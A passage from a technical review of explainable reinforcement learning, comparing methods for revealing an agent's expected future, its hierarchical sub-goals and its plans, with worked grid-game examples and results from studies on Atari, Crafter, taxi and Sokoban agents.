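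Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by time instead. Their example is a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 each, or up to reach a treasure chest worth 4. With $\gamma = 0.95$, flying down has a Q-value of 3.52 and flying up 3.26. These look similar, but the expected rewards behind them are very different:

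| | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Temporal reward decomposition trains the agent's network to output a row of expected rewards for each action instead of a single number. The row has one entry for each of the next $N$ rewards and a last entry for the total of all later rewards. The entries add up to the Q-value, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. The row can't be recovered from the Q-value alone, since many different rows have the same total.

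The agent learns the rows by comparing its predictions at successive steps. After the drone's first move down, the row for its new position begins 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86. The agent multiplies the row by 0.95, shifts it one place to the right and puts the reward just received (0) at the front. The result, which begins 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, is the training target for the first move. When Towers and colleagues trained only the total, the network did not learn to split it correctly.

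The new agents were adapted from existing agents for Atari games. With 25 predicted steps, they scored 399 in Breakout (the originals scored 387), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (2,433). The change therefore seems to do little harm to performance, although training ran about 10% slower. But each explanation describes the new agent, which may not expect exactly the same future as the original.

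In a Space Invaders position, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps. It was confident about rewards after 6 and 15 steps, but its prediction of a later one was spread over steps 30 to 40. Since each reward in these examples was either 0 or 1, the expected reward at a step is also the probability the agent assigns to receiving a reward at that step.

Comparing an agent's predictions for two actions can show whether the choice between them has a lasting effect. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent predicted an earlier reward for firing at once than for waiting. After that the two predictions converged, apparently because the agent expected to fire a moment later even if it waited.

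The method meets Lin and colleagues' condition because the agent chooses its action by adding up the row. However, it describes the future only as rewards. In Sokoban, it might show that the agent expects to get a box onto a target in about twelve steps, but not which box or which target. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) uses a language model to summarise the predicted rewards in words for people without technical knowledge. The section on whether explanations help people foresee what an agent will do covers how users fared with these explanations.

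### When events will happen

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting events that people have chosen, not just rewards. For a given state and action, the method estimates the probability of each event at each later step, assuming that the agent follows its usual policy after that action.

They tested the method on a taxi that uses one unit of fuel per move and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic each time. The taxi loses 100 points if it runs out of fuel. With 10 units in the tank, the method predicted that the taxi would pick up its passenger around step 4 or 5 and reach the destination around step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it predicted that the taxi would probably refuel first and reach the passenger only after about step 18. A person looking at the two starting positions could not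 easily have known that one unit of fuel would change what the taxi did next.

The predictions can also reveal risks in an action the agent prefers. In one state, the agent chose to go south, which would probably get the passenger to the destination by step 7. But the method also gave a probability of about 0.5 that the taxi would run out of fuel at step 6. An owner who saw this in advance might well want to change the reward.

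To learn these probabilities, the method first estimates running totals, then subtracts each total from the next. If the taxi is expected to make 0.20 pickups in its first five moves and 0.85 in its first six, the probability of a pickup on the sixth move is 0.65. Using totals lets the method learn from exploratory driving, including actions the policy would never take, so it can also explain why the taxi did not go east.

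Ruggeri and colleagues checked the predictions against exact probabilities, which they could calculate because the problem is small. They conclude that the explanations are reliable, and the typical error was below 0.025. However, the largest error, averaged over ten training runs, was 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.21 to 0.78 for actions it did not choose, depending on the event. A low average is easy to achieve when most events have almost no chance of happening at most steps. The large errors for rejected actions are a particular problem for "why not?" questions.

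The separate probabilities also don't show which events occur together. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi still has some chance of refuelling, because it turns back if it meets traffic early on. The refuelling curve shows how likely refuelling is at each step, but an observer has to work out that it depends on meeting traffic early.

This method doesn't change the agent and treats its policy as a black box. It is consistent with the theorem of Yau and colleagues because it learns from new experience instead of extracting the future from Q-values. It therefore estimates what will happen under the policy, which may differ from what the agent expected.

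### What would have changed the choice

Another way to examine an agent's expectations is to change something in its current situation. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Their agent has one network that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates the total reward still to come. They edited one feature of a state at a time and watched the critic's estimate.

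In Crafter, a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. In 95.6% of the states tested, the critic gave a higher value to having both the pickaxe and a diamond in view than to having only one of these or neither, compared with 25% expected from random ranking. For iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7%. The critic also gave a higher value to a ripe plant than to an unripe one in 99.3% of cases, compared with 50% expected from random ranking.

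These results show that the critic takes account of the conditions for a reward, but they don't show which future it expects. The same agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava, which stops the game without a penalty. Just before it did so, the critic's estimate was negative in 72% of cases, and the agent's food, water or energy was almost always low. Naderi and colleagues infer that the agent was avoiding a slow loss of health. This is plausible, but the inference relies on the agent's low supplies, because a negative total doesn't show which losses produced it. The researchers suggest that estimating a vector would be better than estimating a single number.

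Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, start from the action a person expected and work back to a situation in which the agent would have taken it. Their agent already has a world model, and they add a reverse one, trained on the same experience played backwards. The explanation has three steps:

1. The person names the action they expected.
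2. The ordinary world model predicts the state that this action would have produced.
3. The reverse model generates an image of the state that should have come before it.

Someone who can't retrain the agent may still be able to use the image. For example, if it shows a clear path where there is now a box, they can move the box. But the reverse model has learned only which states tended to come before an action, so its image shows a typical state, and the agent might take the same action in many others. Running the policy on the generated state would check whether the agent does take the action there.

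Singh and colleagues recruited 70 people online to test whether the images help. Participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter. In each of four scenarios, somebody had tampered with the environment, and participants had to identify, from 16 possible answers, which object was involved and what had happened to it. The game used odd ingredients such as lava so that participants couldn't guess the answer from common sense. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. Next to each snapshot, the 37 people in the treatment group also saw an image of what the agent had expected, while the 33 in the control group did not.

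| What had changed | Correct with images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant in every scenario. People who saw the images were also more satisfied with the explanation, trusted the agent more and reported a lower mental workload. They took about as long as the others (3.55 minutes per scenario, compared with 3.68).

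The images clearly helped, but the study's design made the task easier than it would usually be. The researchers trained each agent in a single unchanging environment so that it would fail when something moved. An image of what such an agent expects is close to a picture of the original environment, so participants could find the change by comparing the image with the snapshot. A photograph of the kitchen before the change might have worked just as well, but no group in the study received one. The study also tested whether people could diagnose a failure they had already seen, not whether they could predict the agent's next move.

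### Expected and actual futures

These methods don't all answer the same question, and some describe the agent's expectations while others describe what will actually happen.

| Method | Question it answers | Future it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief map | Which later states does this Q-value rest on? | Expected |
| Embedded self-prediction | Which predicted differences made the agent prefer this action? | Expected |
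| Temporal reward decomposition | When does the agent expect its rewards? | Expected |
| Temporal policy decomposition | How likely is a given event at each later step? | Actual, as estimated from experience |
| Editing the state | Which present conditions affect the expected total? | Expected, as a total only |
| Reverse world model | What should the world have looked like for another action? | Expected |
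| Running the policy in a simulator | What will the agent do from here? | Actual, if the simulator is accurate |

According to Yau and colleagues, the future an agent expects can differ from the actual future for reasons such as chance, biases in the learning method, unrepresentative training data, and changes in the environment since training, including changes in how other agents behave. A self-driving car that learned on empty roads might expect a clear junction and find a queue. A forecast of the actual future is more useful to someone about to cross the road, who needs to know what the car will do when it gets there. A developer who wants to know why the car approached so fast needs to know what it expected.

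If an agent's expectations are accurate, a belief map adds little to a good simulation, as one NeurIPS reviewer noted. The reviewer added that simulating the agent is usually fairly easy. In its overall assessment, NeurIPS said the work rests on a major assumption, that the agent's model doesn't match the true environment, and asked for experiments showing that this happens in the real world. The weak blackjack agent shows that such a mismatch can occur and that a belief map can reveal it, but the researchers created that mismatch deliberately by restricting the agent's training data.

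## Sub-goals as world states, images, words or embeddings

A belief map shows which later states an agent's value estimate depends on, but not which of them the agent is working towards. A hierarchical agent produces that information as it runs. Its high-level policy picks a sub-goal every few steps, and its low-level policy picks the actions, usually earning a reward for reaching the sub-goal or getting closer to it. An observer who could read the sub-goals would know what the agent was going to attempt before it moved.

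Whether people can understand an agent's sub-goals depends on their form. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a review of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) caution that only some of the field's algorithms produce behaviour people can interpret. In their example, a robot's plan to "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor" is much easier for a person to understand than the forces at its joints. But in many designs, the high-level policy passes down a vector that people can't read as a sub-goal.

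A small grid game makes the forms easier to compare. The agent starts at (1,2), a key lies at (1,0), and (4,2) is the square in front of a locked door. A sensible sub-goal is "be at the door holding the key". This is a condition of the world that is true in many different states, because it doesn't specify, for example, which way the agent is facing or where any other objects are.

### A direction in a learned space

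Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, express each sub-goal as a direction. Their high-level policy, the Manager, turns what is on the screen into a vector $s_t$ and outputs a direction $g_t$ in which that vector should change. The low-level policy, the Worker, earns

$$r_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos\big(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big)$$

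The cosine is 1 when the vector has changed in exactly the requested direction, 0 when the change is at right angles to it, and −1 when the change is in the opposite direction. The average covers the last $c = 10$ steps.

Suppose the vector had only two components, one for closeness to the door and one for having the key, and the Manager set the goal (0.6, 0.8). A change of (0.6, 0.8) would have a cosine of 1 with that goal, and so would a change in the same direction a tenth as large. A change of (1, 0), moving closer to the door without getting the key, would have a cosine of 0.6. Since only the direction counts, no particular state completes the goal. In a real agent, the components also have no labels.

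Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because the Worker can move the vector in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. A direction, such as "swim up for air" in a submarine game, can also be useful in many places. They trained the Manager separately from the Worker because training both with a single signal would have left the goals without meaning of their own.

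They interpreted the directions afterwards by searching, for each moment in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for the later frame that best fitted the current direction. Many directions matched the same few frames, including ones at a ladder and a key, which earlier researchers had chosen by hand as sub-goals. But the search needs frames the agent has not yet reached, so it cannot be used during live play. It also returns a best match for every direction, even when the fit is poor. Another of their tests could help forecast what the agent will do. They kept one goal fixed throughout an episode of the submarine game and watched what the Worker did, which is how they identified the goal for surfacing.

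*HERAKLES* (2025), a paper on agents built with language models, still includes this design as a baseline, with the same ten-step horizon.

### An embedding of a target state

A vector can also stand for a place to end up. Sukhbaatar, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Goal Embeddings via Self-Play for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, train the low-level policy with a game between two policies called Alice and Bob. In a maze, Alice takes five steps and stops in some state $s^*$. The maze resets, and Bob has seven steps to reach the same state. His reward is

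$$R_B = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D(s_t, s^*) \le \epsilon \text{ at any step}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $D$ is a distance between states. Alice earns $1 - R_B$, so she keeps looking for tasks that Bob cannot yet do. Bob's network compresses each target state into three numbers. After this practice, a high-level policy called Charlie takes over from Alice and sends Bob three numbers every five steps, with no target state attached.

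Their test maze closely resembles the grid game, since the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure. They plotted the three numbers for every possible state of one maze. The points lay on two separate planes, one for states with the door locked and one for states with it unlocked, and the layout of the maze was visible within each plane. A person could use such a plot to find the state nearest to Charlie's numbers.

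This requires a maze small enough to list every state and an embedding with few enough numbers to plot. Charlie can also output a point between the planes, where there may be no state. Because Bob keeps learning from the task's reward while Charlie trains, his response to the same numbers may change.

### A change in the observed state

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, avoid a learned code altogether. In their method, HIRO, the high-level policy asks for a change $g_t$ in the observation itself, and the low-level policy earns

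$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}\rVert_2$$

which is the negative of its remaining distance from the target. After each step, HIRO subtracts the progress already made from $g_t$, so the target stays in the same place.

If the observation in the grid game is (column, row, keys held), the agent starts at (1,2,0). The sub-goal "be at the door holding the key" is then the target (4,2,1), a change of (+3, 0, +1) from the start. A person can read every component and calculate how far the agent still has to go.

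The reward may not weigh the components as a person would. The agent is penalized 1 per step for standing at the door without the key, and the same for standing one square away with it. The goal also describes a complete state instead of a condition. Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", with goals that specified the position of its body and the angle of every limb. An observer can draw the pose that the high-level policy sets as a goal, but can't tell from it whether the angle of the left hind leg matters.

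### A target position

*Dot-to-Dot* (Beyret, Shafti and Faisal, 2019) expresses sub-goals in a simpler readable form. A simulated robot arm has to move a cube to a target, and the high-level policy picks an intermediate position for the cube, shown on screen as a green dot. In another task, a robot hand turns a cube, and the sub-goal is an orientation. The low-level policy learns partly from its failures, because training treats the position where the cube ended up as though it had been the goal.

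They also drew a heat map of the table showing how much the high-level policy valued each possible position for the dot. Early in training, the values hardly differed across the table. Afterwards, the highest-valued area was about halfway between the cube and its target. The map shows the alternatives as well as the chosen sub-goal.

In the grid game, a dot in front of the door could mean "the agent should be here" or "the key should be here", depending on which object the designers chose. The dot could not show that the agent should be holding the key, because a key lying on the floor there would match it equally well.

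### A vector that becomes a picture

Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, built an agent called Director that learns from camera images. Its world model compresses what it has seen into 1,024 numbers and can turn such a vector back into an image. The high-level policy picks a new goal vector $g$ every eight steps, and the low-level policy earns

$$r_t = \frac{g}{m}\cdot\frac{s_{t+1}}{m}, \qquad m = \max\big(\lVert g\rVert, \lVert s_{t+1}\rVert\big)$$

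This reward is a cosine similarity that also accounts for length. If the state vector points in the right direction but is only half as long as the goal, the reward is 0.5 instead of 1. Director's goals therefore have an end point, unlike the directions in FeUdal Networks.

The agent uses only the vectors, but people can look at the images decoded from them. In a maze, the images showed the agent heading for a purple wall, then for the object that gives the reward. In Crafter, the Minecraft-like game, they showed more wood and stone in the inventory at the bottom of the screen, and a cave or small island to hide in as night fell. In the grid game, a decoded goal might show the agent at the door with a key in its inventory.

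*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to a real robot arm. It has no low-level policy and no reward. One world model predicts in long jumps, and its first predicted vector $\tilde z_1$ becomes the sub-goal. A second model, which predicts in short steps, then searches for the actions $a_1,\dots,a_h$ that minimise

$$\lVert \tilde z_1 - F(a_{1:h}; z_1)\rVert_1$$

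which is the sum of the differences between the sub-goal and the predicted result. A decoder can draw the sub-goals, but the researchers added it only for illustration, and it plays no part in training or planning.

### A sentence

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2023) has the high-level policy write sub-goals as instructions in English. The researchers first recorded pairs of people playing in a simulated 3D world, where one person typed instructions and the other carried them out. The low-level policy learned to copy the second person's actions, given the instruction and the view, so it needed no reward for reaching sub-goals. The researchers then froze it and trained the high-level policy both to imitate the typed instructions and to earn reward in the task, issuing a sentence every eight steps.

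In the tasks used by Ahuja and colleagues, an agent opens a gate by placing an object of the right colour on a sensor, then collects a golden apple behind it. A natural instruction would be "Take the key to the door". Unlike a target state or a picture, this sentence leaves out irrelevant details, but it may also leave out a relevant one, such as which of several keys to take. Ahuja and colleagues call language a lossy channel, and specifying which object to pick up can be difficult in their harder levels, which contain distracting objects.

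The table shows the example in each form.

| Form | "Be at the door holding the key" becomes | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Direction (FeUdal Networks) | A direction of change in an unlabelled vector | Which later frames fit it best, or what the agent does if the direction stays fixed |
| Embedded state (self-play) | Three numbers | Which known state is nearest, if the maze is small |
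| Change in observation (HIRO) | (+3, 0, +1) | Every component, and the remaining distance |
| Position (Dot-to-Dot) | A dot in front of the door | Whether the chosen object reaches the dot |
| Decodable vector (Director) | A picture of the agent at the door, possibly with a key | Anything visible in the picture |
| Sentence (Ahuja and colleagues) | "Take the key to the door" | Whether it comes true, if the wording is clear |

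### Why designers use embeddings

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. If the low-level policy had to match all of them, most of its training would go towards matching walls and floor, and a passing cloud could make the goal impossible to reach. Sukhbaatar and colleagues want a goal space that covers every useful sub-task, leaves out irrelevant details, and contains only goals the low-level policy can reach. Self-play helps because Alice can only set tasks by changing something, so the embedding tends to record what the agent can control.

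Even a compressed vector can be too large for the high-level policy to choose. Hafner and colleagues reduce Director's vector of 1,024 numbers to a code with eight slots and eight options per slot, which still allows almost 17 million goals.

When the observation already consists of a few meaningful measurements, an embedding may only hinder the agent. Nachum and colleagues compared HIRO with an otherwise identical version that used learned goals in the style of FeUdal Networks. The table gives success rates on three tasks, averaged over ten runs.

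| | Reach the end of a maze | Push a block aside | Push a block into a gap and cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in the raw observation | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| Goals in a learned space | 0% | 0% | 0% |

They attribute the difference to early training. With raw observations, the low-level policy gets a useful reward from the start, whereas learned goals mean little until the agent has learned a good embedding. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports reproducing HIRO, but did not repeat the comparison with learned goals. Nachum and colleagues had to write their own version of FeUdal Networks because the official code was not available. Their tasks also favoured raw goals because the agent was given the robot's coordinates. Director had no such coordinates to use as goals, and solved ant mazes using only a first-person camera and readings from the robot's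 joints.

The other readable designs did not obviously perform worse, but they had other drawbacks. Dot-to-Dot learned slightly more slowly than a standard method on the easier of two tasks and slightly faster on the harder one. Director took about 20% more computing time than the non-hierarchical agent it was based on. The sentence-writing agent learned hard levels that a non-hierarchical agent could not, but it needed recordings of people. The agent learned none of the tasks when Ahuja and colleagues trained its high-level policy only to imitate instructions, or only to earn reward.

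Such gains are mostly evidence that sub-goals help, and little evidence that making them readable does. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, for example, the robot arm picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 70% of trials with a hierarchy and 0% without one, even though the sub-goals were plain vectors.

A fixed list of readable sub-goals has another drawback. Klissarov and colleagues warn that restricting an agent to a predefined set of skills can exclude the best behaviour. For example, a ready-made skill for opening doors may fail on a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle. Hierarchical policies with descriptions such as "Get object o" are still the easiest of all to follow, and Saulières classes them as interpretable.

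### Finding sub-goals in an agent that sets none

Most trained agents have a single policy and never output a sub-goal. One option is to look instead for bottleneck states in the environment, which many routes pass through, such as a doorway between two rooms. Researchers have found such states by sending an agent on random walks, then used them as sub-goals for training. Since a bottleneck depends on the layout and not on any particular policy, the trained agent may never pass through it.

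Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, look for states that matter to one trained policy, which they call strategic states. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate how likely the policy is to move the agent from each state to each neighbouring state, and find the most likely path between every pair of states. A path of two moves with probability 0.9 each has a likelihood of 0.81, so it beats a single move with probability 0.6.
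2. Sort the states into groups, called meta-states, so that the policy moves easily between states in the same group.
3. In each group, pick a few states that many of the paths out of the group pass through.

In the second step, the method represents each state $s$ by coordinates calculated from the path likelihoods, and chooses groups $\Phi$ with centres $c_\Phi$ to minimise

$$\sum_{\Phi}\sum_{s\in\Phi}\Big[(s-c_\Phi)^2 - \eta\, C(s,\Phi)\Big]$$

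$C(s,\Phi)$ is the number of most likely paths out of the group that pass through $s$, and $\eta$ sets its weight. Suppose a room has five squares, including the doorway, and there are six squares outside. The other four squares in the room have 24 paths to the outside, all through the doorway. A corner square may be on only the six paths that start there.

The third step chooses strategic states $g_1, g_2, \dots$ to maximise

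$$\sum_i C(g_i,\Phi) - \lambda \sum_{i<j}\max\big(\ell(g_i,g_j),\, \ell(g_j,g_i)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the likelihood of the most likely path between two states. The subtraction stops the method from choosing several squares around the same doorway. It adds states one at a time and, in the experiments, stopped when another would improve the total by less than 10%. In the group that contains the agent's final goal, the goal is the only strategic state, so the user has to know what it is.

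On a grid with four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost perfectly, and the strategic states were the doorways. Each room has two doorways. In the two rooms next to the goal room, the method ranked the doorway into the goal room first. Larger games have too many states to list, so Luss and colleagues include only states within a few moves of the current one.

In a game with a key and a door, the researchers trained one policy with the door locked and another with it closed but unlocked. The strategic states they show for the locked door correspond to looking for the key and getting it, and those for the unlocked door correspond to looking for the door and going through it. The researchers wrote these descriptions themselves, because the method outputs complete states and a person has to decide what matters about each.

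A strategic state is also only a state the policy tends to pass through, and the agent may not intend to reach it. "The vase is broken" could easily be a strategic state for the robot that always knocks over a vase, so the method cannot replace the tests of intention described earlier.

Luss and colleagues tested their explanations in a user study based on a small version of Pac-Man. They trained one policy to eat the food and another to hunt the ghost. Participants saw an explanation of one policy and answered "Eat", "Hunt" or "Unclear", ten times with strategic states and ten times with a rival method called VIPER, which groups states by the action the agent takes. The researchers received 37 responses and removed five as likely duplicates. With strategic states, participants identified the policy significantly more often (p = 0.01) and answered "Unclear" less than 5% of the time, compared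 with more than 25% for VIPER.

The result suggests that strategic states help people recognise what an agent is generally trying to do, at least when there are only two very different possibilities. Participants had technical backgrounds and were not asked which strategic state the agent would reach next.

### When the agent does not reach the sub-goal

HIRO's reward can favour leaving the key behind, even when the sub-goal is "be at the door holding the key" and an observer would probably expect the agent to fetch it. In the grid game, the agent could walk straight to the door and wait there without the key, or take three steps to get the key and five more to carry it to the door. The table shows the agent's distance from the target (4,2,1) after each step.

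| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the door | 2.24 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11.7 |
| Key first | 3.32 | 3.74 | 3.61 | 2.83 | 2.24 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.7 |

The reward is the negative of these distances, so over ten steps the agent gets more reward by ignoring the key. Fetching the key gives more reward only if the low-level policy has a planning horizon of at least 18 steps. The observer makes the wrong prediction despite having read the sub-goal correctly.

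Real agents also miss their sub-goals. In one Dot-to-Dot episode, the robot hand ran out of time before it had turned the cube to the intermediate orientation, though it had brought the cube closer. The sub-goal then switched to the final orientation, which the hand reached. Director's high-level policy often learns to pick the most distant goals the low-level policy can achieve, although it chooses again after eight steps. Such goals may help guide the agent even if it rarely reaches them.

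A developer could measure how reliable the sub-goals are by recording each one with the agent's state when it replaces that sub-goal, then reporting how often the two match. Separate match rates for each component of the sub-goal would be more useful than a single average. If the agent reached the requested place 95% of the time but had the requested object only 40% of the time, an observer would know to trust the place more than the object.

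### When a sub-goal works as a signal

The high-level policy receives reward when the task goes well, whether or not its sub-goals describe the outcomes they are chosen to produce. If an impossible sub-goal leads the low-level policy to better results, training will favour that sub-goal.

In the grid game, suppose the high-level policy sets a target of five keys instead of one, (4,2,5), although only one key exists. Over ten steps, the distances now add up to 50.5 for walking straight to the door and 47.5 for fetching the key first. The low-level policy therefore fetches the key, because that total is lower. An observer who took the target literally might think the agent planned to search for four more keys.

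HIRO's training method allows such signals. The low-level policy keeps changing, so a goal in an old record may no longer lead to the recorded actions. HIRO therefore replaces that goal with whichever of ten candidates best explains those actions under the current low-level policy. The candidates are the original goal, the change that actually happened, and eight random variations on that change, so most replacements should be fairly realistic. But the high-level policy still learns which goals produce which behaviour, not which goals accurately describe where the agent will end up.

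When Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained the ant robot by self-play, they found that a goal could act as a direction of travel. Bob, the policy that learned to reach goals, had only practised trips of up to about 0.7 units, but he travelled six units or more when they kept his goal vector fixed for 50 steps. In one of Director's mazes, the decoded goals showed the animation that plays when the agent collects the reward and the game moves it elsewhere. The animation isn't a location the agent can walk to, but a person who knew the game would understand what the agent was after.

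Two checks would help to reveal when a sub-goal is only a signal to the low-level policy, not a state to reach. The first is to keep the sub-goal fixed for longer than usual and see whether the low-level policy stops on reaching it. The second is to put the agent in the state the sub-goal describes and see whether the high-level policy switches to a different sub-goal. Nobody could set up the second check for a request for five keys, which would itself be a warning.

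Ahuja and colleagues reduce the problem by freezing the low-level policy after it has learned from people. The two policies cannot develop a private code together, because the low-level policy keeps responding to each sentence as it learned to from the recordings. The high-level policy could still learn to use an odd sentence that has a useful effect, but its training to imitate human instructions makes this less likely. Even ordinary sentences need interpretation. The instruction "Drop it" was more common in the hard levels, and the researchers suggest that it may correct mistakes by the low-level policy. If so, it may mean "you have picked up the wrong thing" rather than describe a step in a plan.

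### When the picture leaves something out

Director learned to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. The decoded goals showed the robot leaning forward with both feet off the ground, so a viewer might expect it to jump. Hafner and colleagues point out that the goal vector can also contain velocities, which a still image cannot show, and think the high-level policy's goals probably specified a high forward speed too. In the grid game, a first-person view could show the door clearly without showing whether the agent was carrying a key.

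A picture can also show more than the goal is meant to specify. Each of Director's goals is a single point in the space of vectors, so the decoded image has to fill in the whole scene. In Crafter, the high-level policy's goals mostly specified the inventory and, to a lesser extent, the surroundings, but the picture gives both the same prominence. Hafner and colleagues suggest masks that would let the policy specify only the parts of the state that currently matter. A goal would then be much closer to a condition such as "be at the door holding the key".

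A developer could test whether the decoded picture is missing information by turning it back into a vector and giving that to the low-level policy in place of the original goal. If the agent behaves differently, the picture may have left out something the agent was using. The conversion can introduce its own errors, so the developer should first try it on pictures of ordinary states. To find irrelevant details, the developer could change one visible feature of the goal at a time, such as a tree in the background, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

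Small errors may be harder to spot. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, most failures came from imprecise perception, such as misjudged depth, or from near misses. The paper suggests that coarse sub-goals can lose details needed for precise movements. A decoded picture of a gripper around a cup could look right to a person even if the underlying vector were too imprecise for the robot to grasp the cup.

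### Which sub-goal is the true one?

The designs in this section show why researchers have struggled to agree on what a sub-goal is. Klissarov and colleagues base their review on the *option*, a skill made up of a policy and rules for where it can start and when it ends. An option doesn't need an objective. If it has one, they call it a subgoal option, and its label may be a number, an embedding, a goal or a piece of code. They say it is still unclear what makes one way of dividing up a task better than another.

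Suppose the agent in the grid game sends down a request for five keys, then fetches the only key and carries it to the door. At least four answers to "What was its sub-goal?" are reasonable:

- The high-level policy asked for (4,2,5), which is impossible.
- The low-level policy finished at (4,2,1).
- A search for strategic states might pick out the moment when the agent lifted the key.
- A person watching would probably say that it wanted to unlock the door.

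A hierarchical agent's record of the sub-goals one policy sends to another partly answers the question that Gyevnar and Towers found no objective way to answer. But the agent as a whole may be pursuing something different from those sub-goals.

To predict behaviour, it may be enough to treat a sub-goal as a forecast that the agent will make some condition of the world true within a stated number of steps. Anyone can score the forecast "the agent will be at the door with the key within ten steps" without looking inside the network. The score should be compared with how often the condition comes true anyway, since "the agent will still be on the grid" is always correct. A forecast can also be correct when the condition is only a side effect of what the agent is pursuing. This matters little to someone waiting at the door, but it matters a great deal to someone who plans to move the door and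 needs to know whether the agent will still go to it.

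## Reading plans from an agent's internal computation

An agent may plan several moves ahead without ever outputting a sub-goal. The only trace of this planning is in the numbers the agent computes while choosing its next action. Some researchers train a second network to predict the agent's behaviour from these numbers, but this network doesn't explain its predictions. Others try to work out what particular numbers represent, so that a person could see what the agent plans to do.

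### Forecasting the next five moves

Chung and colleagues trained two explicit planners (MuZero and Thinker), an implicit planner (DRC) and a non-planning agent (IMPALA) on Sokoban. They recorded 50,000 moves by each agent and used them to train a separate network on two prediction tasks. The first was to predict the agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. For the second, the researchers painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and the network predicted whether the agent would stand on that square within five steps.

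In the baseline, the predictor received only the current board and the action the agent was taking. In the main experiment, it also received some of what the agent had computed while choosing that action.

| Agent | What the predictor also received |
|---|---|
| MuZero | The line of play its search had visited most, as a series of imagined boards, actions and rewards |
| Thinker | Every line of play it had imagined, with a summary of its search |
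| DRC | The contents of its memory after each round of internal computation |
| IMPALA | The output of its last image-processing layer |

The predictor got all five of MuZero's actions right 40% of the time without the plan and 87% of the time with it. If mistakes on the five actions were independent, accuracy on each action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The hidden numbers of DRC and IMPALA improved the action forecasts only moderately and did not improve the forecasts about the blue square.

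The result for the blue square probably reflects what the agents had learned to ignore. Its colour never affected the reward, so training gave DRC and IMPALA no incentive to represent it. MuZero and Thinker each had a world model trained to reproduce the whole board, so their imagined boards included the blue square. When the predictor also received IMPALA's earlier layers, its forecasts about the square improved slightly, perhaps because those layers still contained information about the colour. This is a drawback for oversight, because if designers leave something important out of the reward, the agent's internal numbers may contain little about it.

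The hidden numbers may have helped predict actions because they contain a plan, or just because they describe the present board in a form that is easier for the predictor to learn from. IMPALA's numbers helped too, which suggests that the second reason accounts for at least some of the gain. Chung and colleagues left the question open because answering it would have meant interpreting the numbers.

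### Simulating the agent instead

The researchers also forecast the behavior of DRC and IMPALA without using the agents' internal computation. They trained a world model alongside each agent, ran the policy in it for five steps, and gave the resulting boards and actions to the predictor. Forecasts of both the actions and the blue square were better than those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans. The world model closely matched the real game, so the agent behaved almost identically in both.

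Chung and colleagues then made the world model worse in three ways:

- They shrank the network. In one example, it predicted that the agent would push a box through a wall, and the blue square vanished from its predictions.
- They cancelled a random 25% of the agent's moves, which a model that always makes a single prediction can't represent. The agent gradually faded from the predicted boards.
- They displayed the agent up to one square away from its real position. In the example they show, the agent disappeared from the predictions completely.

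Action forecasts generally degraded less when they used the plans of MuZero and Thinker than when they used simulations of DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues explain this by saying that an agent can still make plans with an inaccurate model, but a simulated policy has to react to distorted boards unlike any it saw in training, and may do something it would never do in the real game. For forecasts about the blue square, neither approach was consistently better. The researchers trained only one agent of each kind for each of these settings, so this comparison is less reliable than the main result.

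Simulation also requires a world model that predicts what the agent observes. This is manageable for an 8×8 board but much harder for camera images of a real road.

In all these experiments a machine did the forecasting, and a person would learn nothing from looking at the numbers in DRC's memory.

### Two questions about every square

Bush and colleagues set out to discover whether those numbers contain a plan. They guessed that a Sokoban agent would build its plan from facts about individual squares, and chose two questions to ask about each square:

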